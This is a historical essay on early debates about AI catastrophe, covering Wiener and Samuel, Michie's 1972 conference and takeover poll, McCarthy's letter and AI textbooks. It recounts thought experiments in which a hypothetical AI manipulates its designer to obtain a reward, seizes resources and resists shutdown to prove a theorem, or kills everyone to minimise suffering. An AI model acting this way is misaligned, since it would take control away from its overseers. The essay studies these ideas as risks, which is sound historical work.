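Samuel's argument does not help the owner of the bottle factory. The factory has no will, and it bankrupts the owner by carrying out its programmer's intention, exactly as Samuel required. The phrase "the intentions of the programmer" can mean what the programmer wrote down or what the programmer wanted. Samuel's premise is about what the programmer wrote down, but people are safe only if that matches what the programmer wanted. His "subsidiary intentions" make the problem worse, since they can include things the programmer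 never thought of. A machine told to win a war game on points may derive the subsidiary aim of sacrificing a city, and on Samuel's account that aim would come from the programmer.

Samuel's own account of checkers supports Wiener's doubt that people would see the results of their mistakes in time to correct them. Burck reports that Samuel insisted his program beat him only because its memory, accuracy and speed let it carry out in a few seconds an analysis that would take a person years. Samuel meant this to show that the machine was not superior to man, but it also means that a person would need years to check the machine's reasoning before it moved. A defender of Samuel could answer that giving a machine the right instructions is an ordinary part of programming, and that people correct their mistakes when they see the results. This was true for most of the machines of 1960, but it assumes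 that people see the results in time.

Wiener and Samuel disagreed less about the facts than the word "refutation" suggests. Both thought that a program follows its instructions and that its moves can still surprise its programmer. Wiener called such surprises originality and Samuel would not, but what they are called doesn't affect how dangerous they are.

Samuel also could not speak for all AI researchers. He thought it absurd to regard people as mechanical, yet Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the field's founders, came close to that view. They told Burck that man is no more or less determinate than a computer, that genes program him at birth, and that a program would one day do practically everything a human brain can. Marvin Minsky of MIT believed that an era dominated by intelligent problem-solving machines was about to begin, and predicted that in thirty years computers would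 in many ways be smarter than people. These researchers were optimists, and nothing in the article suggests that they feared their machines. But they could hardly have relied on Samuel's reason for feeling safe, that people would always understand more than the machines they built.

### Later statements on both sides

In *Artificial Intelligence* (Samuel, 1962), an article for a journal of political and social science, Samuel declared that AI was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". The threat he had in mind was at least partly unemployment, which he expected AI to reduce. He also described two approaches to building intelligent machines. Some researchers tried to understand intellectual processes such as search, planning and learning, and then program them. Others tried to reproduce the supposed behaviour of the brain by studying networks with random connections. The second approach matters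 to his case against Wiener because, unlike the first, it may not require people to understand how the machine thinks. Samuel considered an independent brain-like machine wildly improbable, but today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks, which people train on examples without fully understanding how the finished systems work.

Wiener went on using Samuel's program as an example and showed no sign that the reply had moved him. In *God and Golem, Inc.*, a short book that grew partly out of lectures at Yale in 1962, he named Samuel and asked whether a creator can play a real game against his own creature. In the Book of Job and *Paradise Lost*, God contends with the Devil, whom he created. Wiener argued that the contest is a sham if God is all-powerful, but that a creator with limited powers, such as the inventor of a game-playing machine, may lose. He also defined learning in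 a way that doesn't require a mind. A system learns if it turns incoming messages into outgoing ones by some method and adjusts that method to do better by a fixed criterion of merit. What the system learns to do therefore depends on the criterion, as it had in the war game.

Wiener made the point again in *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, an interview in U.S. News & World Report on 24 February 1964, a few weeks before he died. Asked whether computers might someday get the upper hand, he said there was "definitely" a danger, essentially that of intellectual laziness. He said people worshipped gadgets and wanted to leave hard decisions to "Tin Mike", and that if this ended badly it would be suicide rather than murder. He thought machines would not learn more than people for a long time, if ever, and that robots taking over the earth were science fiction unless people handed everything to them.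 On nuclear war, he repeated that a computer could win "technically and destroy everything". He argued that any criterion of success in a war game was artificial, because nobody had fought a war with atomic weapons on both sides and so there were no experts in it. He wanted systems that would show people what would happen if they pushed the button, and above all when not to push it.

By then Wiener's position was closer to Samuel's than either man's tone suggests. He agreed that the trouble would start with people, and he did not predict that machines would rebel. But Samuel was reassured that machines only do what people have told them to do, while Wiener feared what people would tell them.

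The exchange ended with a comment Samuel wrote on a 1952 paper of Wiener's for an edition of Wiener's collected works. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) praised the paper as level-headed but regretted that Wiener had later developed an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. He thought events had shown the fears to be "largely unjustified", since computers had done a great deal of good. Twenty years without a disaster was some evidence against Wiener's gloomier remarks about factories and jobs, but little evidence about fast learning machines in charge of irrevocable decisions, because few people had yet built or used any.

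Samuel's comment also undercuts his claim that Wiener had changed his views. Samuel quoted Wiener's 1952 statement that the dangers of the machine were not those of an independent will, and came merely from "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Samuel read this as complacency, but it expresses the same worry as the bottle factory example. Wiener had also already ruled out the independent will that Samuel's refutation would deny eight years later.

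### A field under suspicion

Samuel wrote at a time when the public was nervous about computers. American manufacturers had only seven general-purpose digital machines in 1951 and about 7,500 ten years later, according to Hong, and many people feared for their jobs. In 1961 the poet Felicia Lamport joked in verse that thinking machines would "make mincemeat of Wieners". After the exchange in *Science*, one newspaper reported that "IBM Experts" saw no threat of electronic brains taking over the world (Freethink reproduces the clipping). IBM sold computers and had an obvious interest in calming people, but that doesn't affect whether Samuel's argument was sound.

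Attitudes to these machines had become a subject of their own. On 30 September 1960, two weeks after Samuel's reply, Paul Armer produced a paper called *Attitudes toward Intelligent Machines* at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. *Datamation* magazine published an article by him under the same title in March 1963, according to a bibliography reproduced by Ptak (2011). People who worked with computers were being asked to account for them, and it was natural to treat alarm as a problem of public opinion.

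U.S. News & World Report asked Robert Fano, who directed a large computing project at MIT, whether to halt computer technology before it was too late. He said you could no more stop it than stop a river from reaching the sea, though you could build dams to control the flow. He compared a computer to a knife, which is dangerous only in irresponsible hands and which nobody would ban. The knife comparison doesn't cover Wiener's case, in which a responsible person starts a machine with good intentions and the wrong instructions.

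### Whether anyone continued the debate

The exchange meets some of the conditions for a considered verdict. Wiener set out an explicit argument, and Samuel, a leading researcher, published his reasons for rejecting it in one of the most widely read scientific journals. But the central passage of Samuel's reply does not refute Wiener's strongest point, and he wrote on his own behalf rather than for a panel or society. An outsider in 1960 could reasonably have given Samuel's opinion some weight, since he knew more about learning machines than almost anyone, but his colleagues disagreed with some of its premises.

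Wiener also raised the paradox of the intelligent slave in *Dimensions of Mind*, the proceedings of a philosophy meeting at New York University. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) reports that other contributors discussed the related questions of whether a machine could have a soul or be conscious, although a history of AI rights would naturally pick out such passages. During the 1960s social critics such as Lewis Mumford and Jacques Ellul attacked technology for escaping human control. According to Hong, they meant bureaucracy, automation and the worship of efficiency. They did not examine how a learning program might go wrong.

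RAND and similar institutions paid analysts to study how a nuclear war might begin, including by accident, and the analysts criticised one another in print. One analyst, Albert Wohlstetter, objected when eminent physicists claimed authority on the subject, because as far as he knew none of them had studied how military operations would go in such a war. In Hong's summary, building the bomb did not make scientists experts on strategy. Nobody set up a comparable group to study machines with badly chosen goals, and it was neither Wiener's job nor Samuel's to study them.

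Much later, people interested in AI catastrophe were somewhat surprised to come across Wiener's article. *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences*, a post on Less Wrong, a forum where people discuss the danger, remarked on how strongly the article overlapped with the forum's own themes. Stuart Russell used Wiener's warning about the purpose put into the machine in his own argument that AI researchers had started from mistaken assumptions. Yet in 2022 *Toward Ethical AIED*, a paper on AI in education that discusses Russell's argument, called Wiener's advice "to date largely disregarded".

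## The 1972 conference and poll on machines taking over

Two years after Good asked for an association to consider the dangers of ultraintelligent machines, Donald Michie, an old friend of his from Bletchley Park, tried to start such a discussion. Michie directed the Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception at Edinburgh University ("machine intelligence" was then the usual British name for AI research). In June 1972 he and nine other men, nearly all of them AI researchers, spent five days at a villa on Lake Como discussing what their work might do to society. Historians had almost forgotten the meeting until *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* (Powell 2023) reconstructed it from archives in New York and London. Also in 1972, Michie asked dozens of computer scientists how great the risk was that machines would take over.

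### From responsibility to implications

Michie first approached the Rockefeller Foundation, an American charity, in August 1970, and after almost two years of correspondence it agreed to fund the conference and host it at its centre, Villa Serbelloni. In April 1971 he was planning a meeting on the "social responsibility" of the machine intelligence researcher, and he listed the threats as unemployment, damage to people's intellectual self-image, and military dangers. By the time the group met, the title had become *The Social Implications of Machine Intelligence Research*. Under that title, researchers could limit themselves to predictions, including favourable ones, without having to say what they owed to other people or, perhaps, whether they should stop their research.

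Michie had written nothing substantial on the subject himself. To persuade the foundation, he sent it a 1971 paper by the psychologist Richard Gregory, who had helped him found the Edinburgh department. Gregory argued that new machines do harm in ways nobody notices at first. Horse-drawn buses, for example, led people to build poor housing in valleys that were hard to drain, and the residents fell ill. He also discussed a machine judge, and concluded that measuring its results could not settle whether to use one, because the question was moral. The scientist Jacob Bronowski advised the foundation that a conference on the same theme and of the same standard deserved support. Gregory had moved to Bristol by then and did not attend.

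The papers Michie selected for the group included Good's 1965 article on the ultraintelligent machine and an article by Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who later became the best-known critic of AI from within computing. Two others were technical and did not address social questions. Michie left out Wiener's 1960 article, so his selection lacked the argument that a machine could do enormous damage by carrying out its instructions exactly.

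### Who came and who was missing

The most eminent guest was John McCarthy, who had organised the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name. Powell places him at MIT, but that spring he was using Stanford University letterhead. Cordell Green also came from Stanford, John Alan Robinson from Syracuse University and Peter Landin from Queen Mary College in London. Daniel Bobrow and Robert Taylor worked for Xerox, Peter Will for IBM and Takayasu Ito for Mitsubishi. The tenth man, Lord Balfour of Burleigh, was a director of the Bank of Scotland with a personal interest in the subject, and Michie invited him as a "lay assessor".

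Michie thought this a varied group, and its members' work experience did vary. Taylor had spent five years at the American defence department's research agency, and several others had experience of both industry and universities. But Michie invited no philosophers, historians or political scientists. The three people known to have turned him down, Seymour Papert, Nils Nilsson and Bernard Meltzer, were all AI researchers too. William Olson, who ran the villa, wrote afterwards that the group had "badly needed" such people in addition to "computerologists".

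A psychologist, Jean Hayes Michie of Strathclyde University, did attend. Her husband, Michie, insisted that she was a "bona fide member" of the conference. Olson conceded the point but counted her among the wives. Green left her out of his outline of the discussion, and nobody can now tell what she contributed.

### Risks, remedies and a guarded conclusion

Green's outline, which he never published, lists dangers that came from people and from relying on the machines. Machine intelligence might help "political megalomaniacs", give democratic governments stronger means of detecting, persuading and coercing their citizens, or set off cut-throat competition between countries. People might also lose their freedom by handing over decisions to machines, or lose control of systems too complex for them to understand, and automatic networks that ran cities might disregard human values.

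In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, published in *Nature*, Michie (1973) explained how people might lose control of a city. Engineers would build networks to run telephones, electricity, sewage, traffic, police, banks, schools and hospitals, and would gradually join them together. This would happen through ordinary computing, even without AI. AI developed for other uses, such as exploring space and the oceans, would later enable the networks to plan and make decisions. City dwellers might then depend on a system that nobody could fully understand or control. As in Butler's *Erewhon*, they would give up control for convenience, and by the time they wanted it back they might be unable to manage without the system.

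The group suggested that governments could monitor and restrict access to large databases, which might hinder a megalomaniac. It also proposed research on programs that could understand other programs, to guard against loss of control. This was sensible because a program might check in seconds what would take a person years, a difference in speed that had worried Wiener, though somebody would still have to check the checking program. Michie also recommended auditing procedures for computer programs, and programs that would teach people to use intelligent systems. Powell objects that the group preferred technical remedies to political ones, and several of its remedies were indeed more AI research.

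Green listed about as many benefits as dangers. Ordinary citizens would have a richer mental life, artists and composers would have perceptive computer aids, and science would advance enormously. The group could not agree on whether it would be good or bad for people to merge with intelligent computers into "mixed societies".

At the end, the participants signed a joint conclusion, which they shared with the foundation. They acknowledged that computing and automation were already having important social consequences, but said that machine intelligence needed more time to develop "to any significant degree". They recommended no action and did not commit to further work.

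### McCarthy's letter

McCarthy gave the fullest reasoning on the subject of any participant in a letter to Michie on 21 April 1972, seven weeks before the conference. The letter sets out in eleven numbered points the position he would take there. Powell treats it as McCarthy's planned speech and quotes only a hopeful remark about policy, but the letter also contains a warning.

McCarthy began by saying that people could probably make programs more intelligent than humans in every way. He did not know when, because some fundamental discoveries were still missing, perhaps ones that needed a Newton or an Einstein. It might take five years or five hundred. He dismissed the science fiction idea that robots and people would live as equals, because a machine that matched a person would become much more intelligent as soon as somebody ran it on the next generation of computer. McCarthy's argument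 required only faster hardware, whereas Good had reached a similar conclusion by supposing that machines would design better machines.

His fourth point was that machines were unlikely to develop human-like goals such as freedom or power. Programmers would have to deliberately imitate the complexity of human motivation, and it would be easier and more useful to build machines that tell people how to achieve their goals within given constraints. McCarthy made this point in private correspondence in 1972, and it is close to the argument about tools and agents that Karnofsky never saw an AI researcher use.

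McCarthy then claimed that people could devise adequate safeguards to make sure they understood the consequences of acting on a computer's advice, but he did not describe any. He expected AI to help people understand the effects of different policies much better than they did in 1972, so he thought handing decisions to computers was unlikely to have startling results. Relying on AI in this way has the same problem as Good's hope that a docile machine would explain how to control it.

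McCarthy thought the largest unknown was how AI would affect human motivation. He wondered whether there was an infinite amount to discover, and whether people who knew everything about the universe would still want to do something like occupy the whole galaxy.

He gave his warning in the seventh and eighth points. He wrote that a lot depended on how researchers achieved AI. They could work out what intelligence is and program computers accordingly, which he advocated and thought most likely to succeed. Or they could build a system that improved itself in ways no human understood, which might be dangerous without precautions. He imagined that a machine whose task was to get its designer to press a reward button might find controlling the designer easier than "catering to his whims". Turing had proposed in 1951 to teach a machine with one key for pleasure and another for pain, but had not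 considered that the machine might learn to manipulate whoever pressed the keys. McCarthy thought existing work of this kind was too primitive to be dangerous.

This example undermines his fourth point. The machine has no human-like desire for freedom or power, and nobody took the trouble to give it one. It seeks control of its designer only because that is the easiest way to get the reward. McCarthy could have answered that he expected people to build AI by the safer route, but then his reassurances would hold only for that route.

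The same is true of his conclusion that policy on human-level AI could wait. He reasoned that by the time people understood AI well enough to produce it, they would know much more about the consequences of different policies, and could also ask the machine. This is reasonable on the first route, where people understand AI before they build it, but on the second they may have a working system before they understand it, as with today's trained neural networks. McCarthy could not have known in 1972 which route would succeed, but his advice covered only one of the two he had described.

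McCarthy also argued against restricting research on the grounds that humanity had too many urgent problems to refuse any help. To anyone who might suggest that people should make scientific discoveries without AI, just as mountaineers do not land on the summit by helicopter, he replied that if science was going to become a game, it had better do so later. He thought less advanced AI, based on what researchers already knew, would matter less to society than home computer terminals and the information systems connected to them. He ended by doubting that the conference would be useful, since "we may just waste each other's time".

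The foundation's papers show that McCarthy attended the meeting as an expert speaker. Powell uses them to correct the philosopher Margaret Boden, who later wrote that McCarthy had refused to join. Perhaps the story of his refusal grew out of doubts like those in his letter.

Karnofsky concluded in 2015 that AI researchers had no hidden counterarguments to the case for catastrophe. McCarthy had some in 1972, so at least one founder of the field had thought about the danger and had reasons not to worry much. But he gave those reasons in a private letter, where his colleagues could not criticise them, and his own eighth point contained the obvious reply to them.

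### Michie's poll

At the villa, Michie gave each participant two copies of a questionnaire, one for the first day and one for the last. It asked when machines would approach the intelligence of an adult human, on a scale from five to fifty years, and whether there was a significant risk of an ultimate "take-over". In 1972 he also put these questions to a larger group and published some of the results at the end of his article in *Nature*.

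Samuel answered Wiener in 1960 by insisting that only what people put into a machine comes out of it. By 1973 Michie, a leading AI researcher, was openly rejecting a simple form of this reassurance. He wrote in the same article that Samuel's own checkers program, which had come to play far better than Samuel did, had helped to discredit the cruder versions of the doctrine.

The larger poll covered 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence. Most of them thought that success would enhance people's intellectual and cultural life rather than cause it to atrophy. Michie used one sentence to report their answers about the risk of "ultimate 'takeover' of human affairs by intelligent machines". Roughly half of the people who answered called this risk "negligible", most of the others called it "substantial", and a few called it "overwhelming". He did not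 comment on these answers, and his chart showed only the answers about timing.

Respondents split roughly equally between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 when asked how long human-level machines would take, according to *Michie Survey*, a page by AI Impacts, a group that collects forecasts about AI. *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) counts 63 answers and gives a median of 50 years, or 2022. The median in nearly every later survey Grace knew of was shorter, at 30 to 40 years, even though early AI researchers have a reputation for absurd optimism. The form seems to have offered only about five options, so someone who expected human-level machines in 35 years may have had to choose 50.

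These answers make it hard to argue that AI researchers in 1972 regarded a machine takeover as a fantasy. They had an interest in playing down the danger, since they were building the machines, yet about half of those who answered would not call it negligible. But the figure is much less reliable than it looks, because Michie did not say how he chose the 67 or how many people he asked. AI Impacts could not establish whether he ran the poll himself, though the questionnaire Powell found makes it likely that he did.

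Michie also did not say how many people skipped the question on takeover. If 60 of the 67 answered, then about 30 thought the risk more than negligible, or 45% of the whole group. If only 30 answered, perhaps because the others found the question silly, the number falls to about 15, or 22%. The answer options were also crude. A respondent who put the risk at 3% had to call it either negligible or substantial, and two people with the same opinion could reasonably have chosen differently. Michie did not define "takeover" either. One respondent may have taken it to mean an enslaved humanity, and another a world in which machines competently ran the economy.

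Michie reported no reasons for the researchers' answers, so even a perfect sample would have shown only how many of them were worried. The poll therefore counts as scattered opinion in this report's terms, although it collected those opinions in one place.

*Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) reports a second study from the period, which was about AI products and their effects rather than machines taking over. It was a Delphi study, in which organisers question experts over several rounds and show them one another's answers in between. Firschein and colleagues asked experts when prototypes and commercial versions of hypothetical AI products would appear, and how desirable the consequences would be. One of the paper's tables appears to repeat Michie's results rather than add independent evidence, and Grace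 thinks this led a later collection of forecasts to count his poll twice by accident. Firschein and colleagues presented the study in August 1973 at the main international conference on AI, where the organisers gave three sessions to the field's funding, applications and impact. So AI researchers had somewhere to discuss AI's effects on society, at least that year.

### The Lighthill report and the charge of bad faith

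Powell argues that the participants were disingenuous in claiming that 1972 was "too early" to speculate, because they willingly predicted the future for five days and listed dangers with some accuracy. She believes they postponed the matter partly because they feared for their funding and partly because they had faith that AI itself would solve social problems.

The threat to funding came from Britain's Science Research Council, which had received a growing number of applications for AI research. Its chairman, Brian Flowers, asked the Cambridge mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's view of the field. Lighthill's *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey* (1972) divided the work into three categories. He approved of advanced automation, which had practical aims, and of computer studies of the brain and nervous system, which had scientific ones. The third category, a "bridge" between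 the other two, consisted largely of building robots and included much of Michie's work. Lighthill found its progress the most discouraging. The council appears to have been concerned about costs, according to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), and Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) shows that it steered Lighthill before he wrote his supposedly independent report.

Michie knew about Lighthill's inquiry before the conference. Lighthill wrote to him on 16 February 1972, and five days later Michie wrote in a letter that Lighthill should either "be for us" or "get with it". Powell says that when Michie set the final agenda, he knew the report would soon shift money away from him. She connects this with the change in his plans, which covered only threats in April 1971 but also covered benefits by the time of the conference.

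The dates fit this only loosely. The report is dated July 1972, a month after the conference, and Michie's earliest response in Agar's notes is an August paper, "On first looking into Lighthill's 'Artificial Intelligence'". In June he probably knew the report might go badly for him, but he may not have known what it would conclude. He may also have added the benefits because a fair assessment needs them.

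The explanation is even harder to apply to the rest of the group. Landin worked at a British university, and Bobrow had come to Edinburgh on a Fulbright lectureship, but the council did not pay for McCarthy's laboratory in California or for research at Xerox, IBM and Mitsubishi. Powell mentions that money for basic research was also becoming scarce in the United States, which could have made the Americans cautious, but she offers no letter in which any of them connects funding with the dangers of AI. She says further research is needed to establish how the two motives influenced each participant.

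The accusation also depends on what the participants said was premature. Powell attributes the phrase "too early to speculate" to McCarthy, but her source is the same page of Boden's book that she says is wrong about his attendance. In his letter, McCarthy speculated freely and said that *policy* could wait. Balfour doubted whether the time was right for "any such exercise", and the joint conclusion was that machine intelligence was not yet advanced enough. Someone can honestly list the dangers of a technology and still think it too early to act on them.

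The state of AI in 1972 gave them good grounds for thinking so. Michie's article in *Nature* describes a Stanford robot that could assemble a car's water pump from two pieces, a gasket and six screws, working by touch because it could not see them. Michie thought building a machine that could go to the tobacconist's and back was much harder than guiding a spacecraft to the Moon, because somebody might have locked the front door or blocked the stairs. Researchers understood least about how to make a machine generalize from examples, which he thought central to intelligence. Nobody could have tested a safeguard for superhuman machines on equipment like this, and any law passed in 1972 would probably have regulated the wrong thing.

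But these reasons for putting off rules don't show that it was too early to study the problem. McCarthy himself thought human-level AI might be only five years away, and roughly a third of the people in Michie's poll expected it in about twenty. Good had already argued for starting the discussion early. McCarthy's reward button also shows that useful work didn't require an advanced machine, since he had found a serious problem just by thinking about how one would behave.

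Meanwhile, AI researchers argued over the Lighthill report publicly and at length. The council published it in 1973 with comments from Michie and three other scientists. In *Review of “Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey”*, McCarthy complained that most AI researchers would immediately lose intellectual contact with Lighthill if they took his categories seriously. Nils Nilsson and ten other American researchers wrote to Flowers. The council had money to allocate, so someone had to find out whether AI research was worth funding. No similar exchange seems to have followed Michie's sentence about takeover in *Nature*.

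### Michie's attempts to continue

Michie went on with the subject almost alone, although Lighthill's report criticised his work especially and damaged his grants. If fear for their funding had made researchers drop the subject, he should have been the first to do so. In *Nature* he described the outline from Villa Serbelloni as an early stage of a study that would take a number of years. In 1973 he asked for £4,000 to spend two years on the study with the same group and extra witnesses on education and politics, subjects he admitted the conference had treated superficially. Balfour had warned him that the others showed "rather little support" for the idea.

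Michie then tried to hold a second conference at Spetsai in Greece in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but each time he failed to find enough money or participants. By then he was discussing the subject mainly with Balfour, the banker, and was looking for what he called "broadening influences" outside AI. He invited Michael Hurst, an Oxford historian whom he wanted to write a book on the subject, and the Labour cabinet minister Shirley Williams. In 1977 he raised social implications again at a machine intelligence workshop in Leningrad.

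His persistence counts against Powell's funding explanation, at least in his case, and she agrees that grouping him with the others would be misleading. Lack of interest explains the others' behaviour at least as well as funding does. Their jobs were to make machines more capable, and McCarthy had told Michie beforehand that he doubted it was useful to talk about the consequences.

Michie also proposed that Edinburgh University teach undergraduates about the philosophy and social implications of machine intelligence. He planned to concentrate on predicting how fast the field would develop in the part of the course on social aspects. The only preliminary reading he recommended was the Delphi study by Firschein and colleagues.

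## What AI textbooks told students about superintelligence

In the 1970s Michie wanted Edinburgh's undergraduates to learn about the social implications of machine intelligence. A generation later, students in many countries could read in their main textbook that AI might end the human race. The book was *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Peter Norvig. By 2013 it was in use at 1,200 universities and was the 22nd most cited publication in computer science, according to MIRI's *Russell and Norvig on Friendly AI* (2013). Textbook authors include what they think newcomers should know, so the three editions before 2015 (1995, 2003 and 2010) are some evidence of how far the danger had become part of an AI researcher's ordinary education.

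### From a closing question to a listed risk

In *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book on keeping control of AI, Russell traces his interest in the subject to David Lodge's novel *Small World*. In the novel, a young literary theorist asks a panel of leading figures what follows if everyone agrees with them. The panellists are dismayed, because they have cared more about combat than about truth. Russell realized that one could ask the leaders of AI a similar question, "What if you succeed?" He writes that the field had always aimed at human-level or superhuman AI but had given little or no thought to what would happen if it succeeded.

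Russell and Norvig called the final section of their first edition "What If We Do Succeed?" They pointed to possible good and bad outcomes and reached no firm conclusions. In a later interview, *Defining Intelligence*, Russell described the picture in 1994 as "fairly balanced", with potentially enormous benefits for mankind.

By 2003 Russell and Norvig had given the danger its own heading. *Philosophical Foundations*, chapter 26 of their second edition, spends thirteen pages on whether machines can act intelligently and really think, then turns to whether people should build them. They wrote that if AI was likely to do more harm than good, people in the field would have a moral responsibility to redirect their research, which went further than the participants at Villa Serbelloni had gone in 1972. They then listed six problems. People might lose their jobs, have too much or too little leisure,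 lose their sense of being unique, or lose some of their privacy. Nobody might be accountable for what AI systems did. The last problem was that success in AI "might mean the end of the human race".

### Three and a half pages

The third edition has almost the same list, but replaces the worry about privacy with a broader one about people using AI for bad ends. Russell and Norvig gave each of the first five problems a paragraph or two, and gave three and a half pages to the possibility that AI could end the human race. That is more than half of the section on ethics and risks, and about a third of one per cent of the main text. *AGI and Friendly AI in the dominant AI textbook*, a post on Less Wrong, points out that they also mentioned the subject twice in the first chapter. Page 12 refers to the singularity, another name for the intelligence explosion. On page 27 they wrote that guaranteeing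 "Friendly AI", AI that does not want to harm people, was a concern they would return to in chapter 26.

There they asked whether an AI system is more dangerous than ordinary software, and gave three reasons why it might be. The system may be wrong about the state of the world, as when a missile defence system detects an attack that isn't happening and launches a counterattack that kills billions. Or its designers may give it the wrong utility function, the rule that scores outcomes and so determines what the system aims for. Their example is a machine told to minimise human suffering, added up over time. Suppose people suffer one unit a year even in paradise. A thousand years of paradise would then add up to 1,000 units of suffering, while a quick extinction might cause only 100. The machine would therefore score best by killing everyone as soon as possible. Wiener's war game had the same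 flaw, because its score left out most of what people cared about.

Russell and Norvig considered the third reason the most serious, and the only one unique to AI. It was that a system that learns may develop in ways nobody intended. They quoted Good on the intelligence explosion, mentioned the more cheerful writings of Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, and discussed Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. They also drew on a 2008 paper by Yudkowsky to explain why a machine's values are hard to choose. A very powerful machine built in 1800 with the morals of the time permanently fixed in it would now be fighting to bring back slavery and take the vote from women. But a machine whose values can change may notice that people think it acceptable to kill insects, partly because insects have primitive brains, and conclude that it is acceptable to kill people for the same reason.

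This is a real dilemma, and they did not claim to have solved it. They described the challenge as one of "mechanism design", with checks and balances to keep machines friendly as they evolve. A reader of the Less Wrong post objected that Yudkowsky had not said this, because in economics and multi-agent systems theory the term means setting rules for many separate agents. Another reader suggested that the wording was a simplification for beginners. The first reader replied that the textbook had already spent five pages on the term in chapter 17, so its writers had either misunderstood Yudkowsky or quietly disagreed with him. The reply is persuasive, and it suggests that even the most attentive authors in the field had not worked through this argument with the people who made it.

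### Minsky's machine

Russell and Norvig ended with two machines whose goals sound harmless. One, from a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, plays chess. The other, which they credited to Marvin Minsky, has to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers. It might take over all the Earth's resources to build more powerful supercomputers.

A proof may take an enormous amount of calculation, so a machine with more computers is more likely to find one. Computers need metal, land and electricity, which people use for other things. The machine's goal is only to find the proof, so it has no reason to leave any of these for people, and it has a reason to stop them from taking its computers away. Like McCarthy's machine with the reward button, it does not need to want power for its own sake to act this way.

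A program that only searches for proofs on one computer cannot seize anything. It would have to know that the outside world contains more computers, and be able to act there. Russell and Norvig concluded that a program needs safeguards if it can "learn and alter itself", even if its owner only wants it to play chess or prove theorems. But it matters more whether the program can make plans and carry them out in the outside world. A program that never changed could do great harm if it could do this over the internet, while one confined to searching for proofs could rewrite itself for years without harming anyone. The example also fits badly under the heading of unintended development, because Minsky's machine never departs from its original goal. The trouble is the goal itself, which was Russell and Norvig's second reason for concern.

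Russell and Norvig cited published papers for Yudkowsky and Omohundro but gave no reference for Minsky's example. They wrote only that he "once suggested" it, which could have been in a talk, a conversation or print. We therefore can't tell from the textbook when Minsky thought of it, how seriously he meant it or what he thought people should do about it. The textbook does show that Russell and Norvig thought the idea worth teaching and were willing to attribute it to one of the field's founders.

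### The answers that students didn't see

The *Philosophical Foundations* chapter also had exercises on these dangers. In one, Good says that ultraintelligent machines will change everything, a talking cheetah replies that speed matters more, and an elephant makes the case for strength. Others ask students to analyse the threats from AI, compare them with those from biotechnology, nanotechnology and nuclear technology, and consider critics who call AI impossible and critics who call it "too possible".

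In their *Instructor's Manual*, Russell and Norvig (2010) gave teachers model answers and asked them not to share these with students. They give a good answer to the cheetah's claim that speed matters more than intelligence. They argue that the very fast and very strong machines we already have changed only the parts of life where speed and strength matter, while every part of life involves choosing what to do. An ultraintelligent machine could also build fast and strong machines when it needed them, but a fast machine can't build an intelligent one.

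Russell and Norvig were much less worried about the threats than a reader of the chapter might expect. They wrote that robots taking over the world did not appear to be "a serious threat in the foreseeable future". They thought that biological and nuclear weapons were more immediate dangers, and that databases, networked cameras and satellite-guided weapons were worse than AI "at least as of today". They considered AI neither impossible nor a looming threat, though they allowed that someone could consistently expect AI to fail and still think success too dangerous to pursue. The manual's copyright goes back to 1995, so some of these answers may be old. But a neighbouring answer discusses technology up to 2008, so they had revised at least part of the chapter for the third edition.

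The two positions are compatible, since a danger can be both grave and distant. Still, the manual was the closest the field's standard textbook came to judging the danger, and it was reassuring. An outsider who wanted to defer to the textbook in 2010 could have cited the manual, although it supported its sentence about robots only by referring back to the text.

In another answer, Russell and Norvig took up the question Samuel and Wiener had disputed, without mentioning the dispute. They agreed that in one sense computers do only what programmers command. But they added that what a programmer consciously tells a computer often has very little to do with what the computer does, as anyone who has written a program with a stubborn bug knows. Samuel's refutation had failed on this point. However, they were discussing whether a checkers program counts as intelligent, and did not apply the point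 to safety.

### Rival textbooks

Students who used other books could learn less about the danger. In *Social and Ethical Consequences*, a section of *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* (2010), David Poole and Alan Mackworth called machines that perceive, decide and act on their own a radical change in technology, and warned that they might take unexpected actions "beyond our control". They then discussed self-driving cars, robot companions for old people, the environment, and whether robots should have rights. They placed the fear that robots will rebel like Frankenstein's monster in "our collective subconscious". They did not mention Good, an intelligence explosion or human extinction.

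Poole and Mackworth still came close to the problem when they observed that the plots of Asimov's stories depend on the difference between what people intend a robot to do and what it does, or between literal and sensible readings of its laws. Wiener had based his whole warning on that difference. Poole and Mackworth blamed it on the laws not being written in a formal language. A formal language would remove ambiguity, but the machine that minimises suffering has a formal instruction and still kills everyone. The two also recalled that the computer scientist Bill Joy had called unsuccessfully in 2000 for a moratorium on robotics, nanotechnology and genetic engineering. They complained that much of the discussion of robot ethics assumed abilities that did not yet exist.

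George Luger's textbook had been in use for more than a decade when he wrote *Welcome to the Fourth Edition!*, its preface. He thought the parts that had lasted well were logic, search, knowledge representation, production systems (programs made of if-then rules), machine learning, and programming in LISP and PROLOG. These are all techniques, and a student could learn them without forming an opinion about superintelligence. The list is a fair picture of what a student needed to become an AI researcher at the time, but it is only weak evidence that Luger ignored the danger, since a preface about a book's most durable chapters would probably not mention a page on ethics even if the book had one.

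### What the passages prove

After 2003 the field's leading textbook had a heading about AI catastrophe, so nobody could reasonably claim that the field had never heard of it. It is less clear how many students read the discussion under that heading. It was in chapter 26 of 27, which in the third edition came after more than a thousand pages of technical material. When a Less Wrong reader asked which parts were suitable for people who would never build AI, another recommended reading the first two chapters and the last two, and skimming the rest. A student who wanted to start building quickly could skip those chapters and miss the discussion of the danger altogether. This would help explain why Karnofsky's friends found in 2014 that many of Bostrom's points were new to their colleagues, though the textbook had covered several of them four years earlier.

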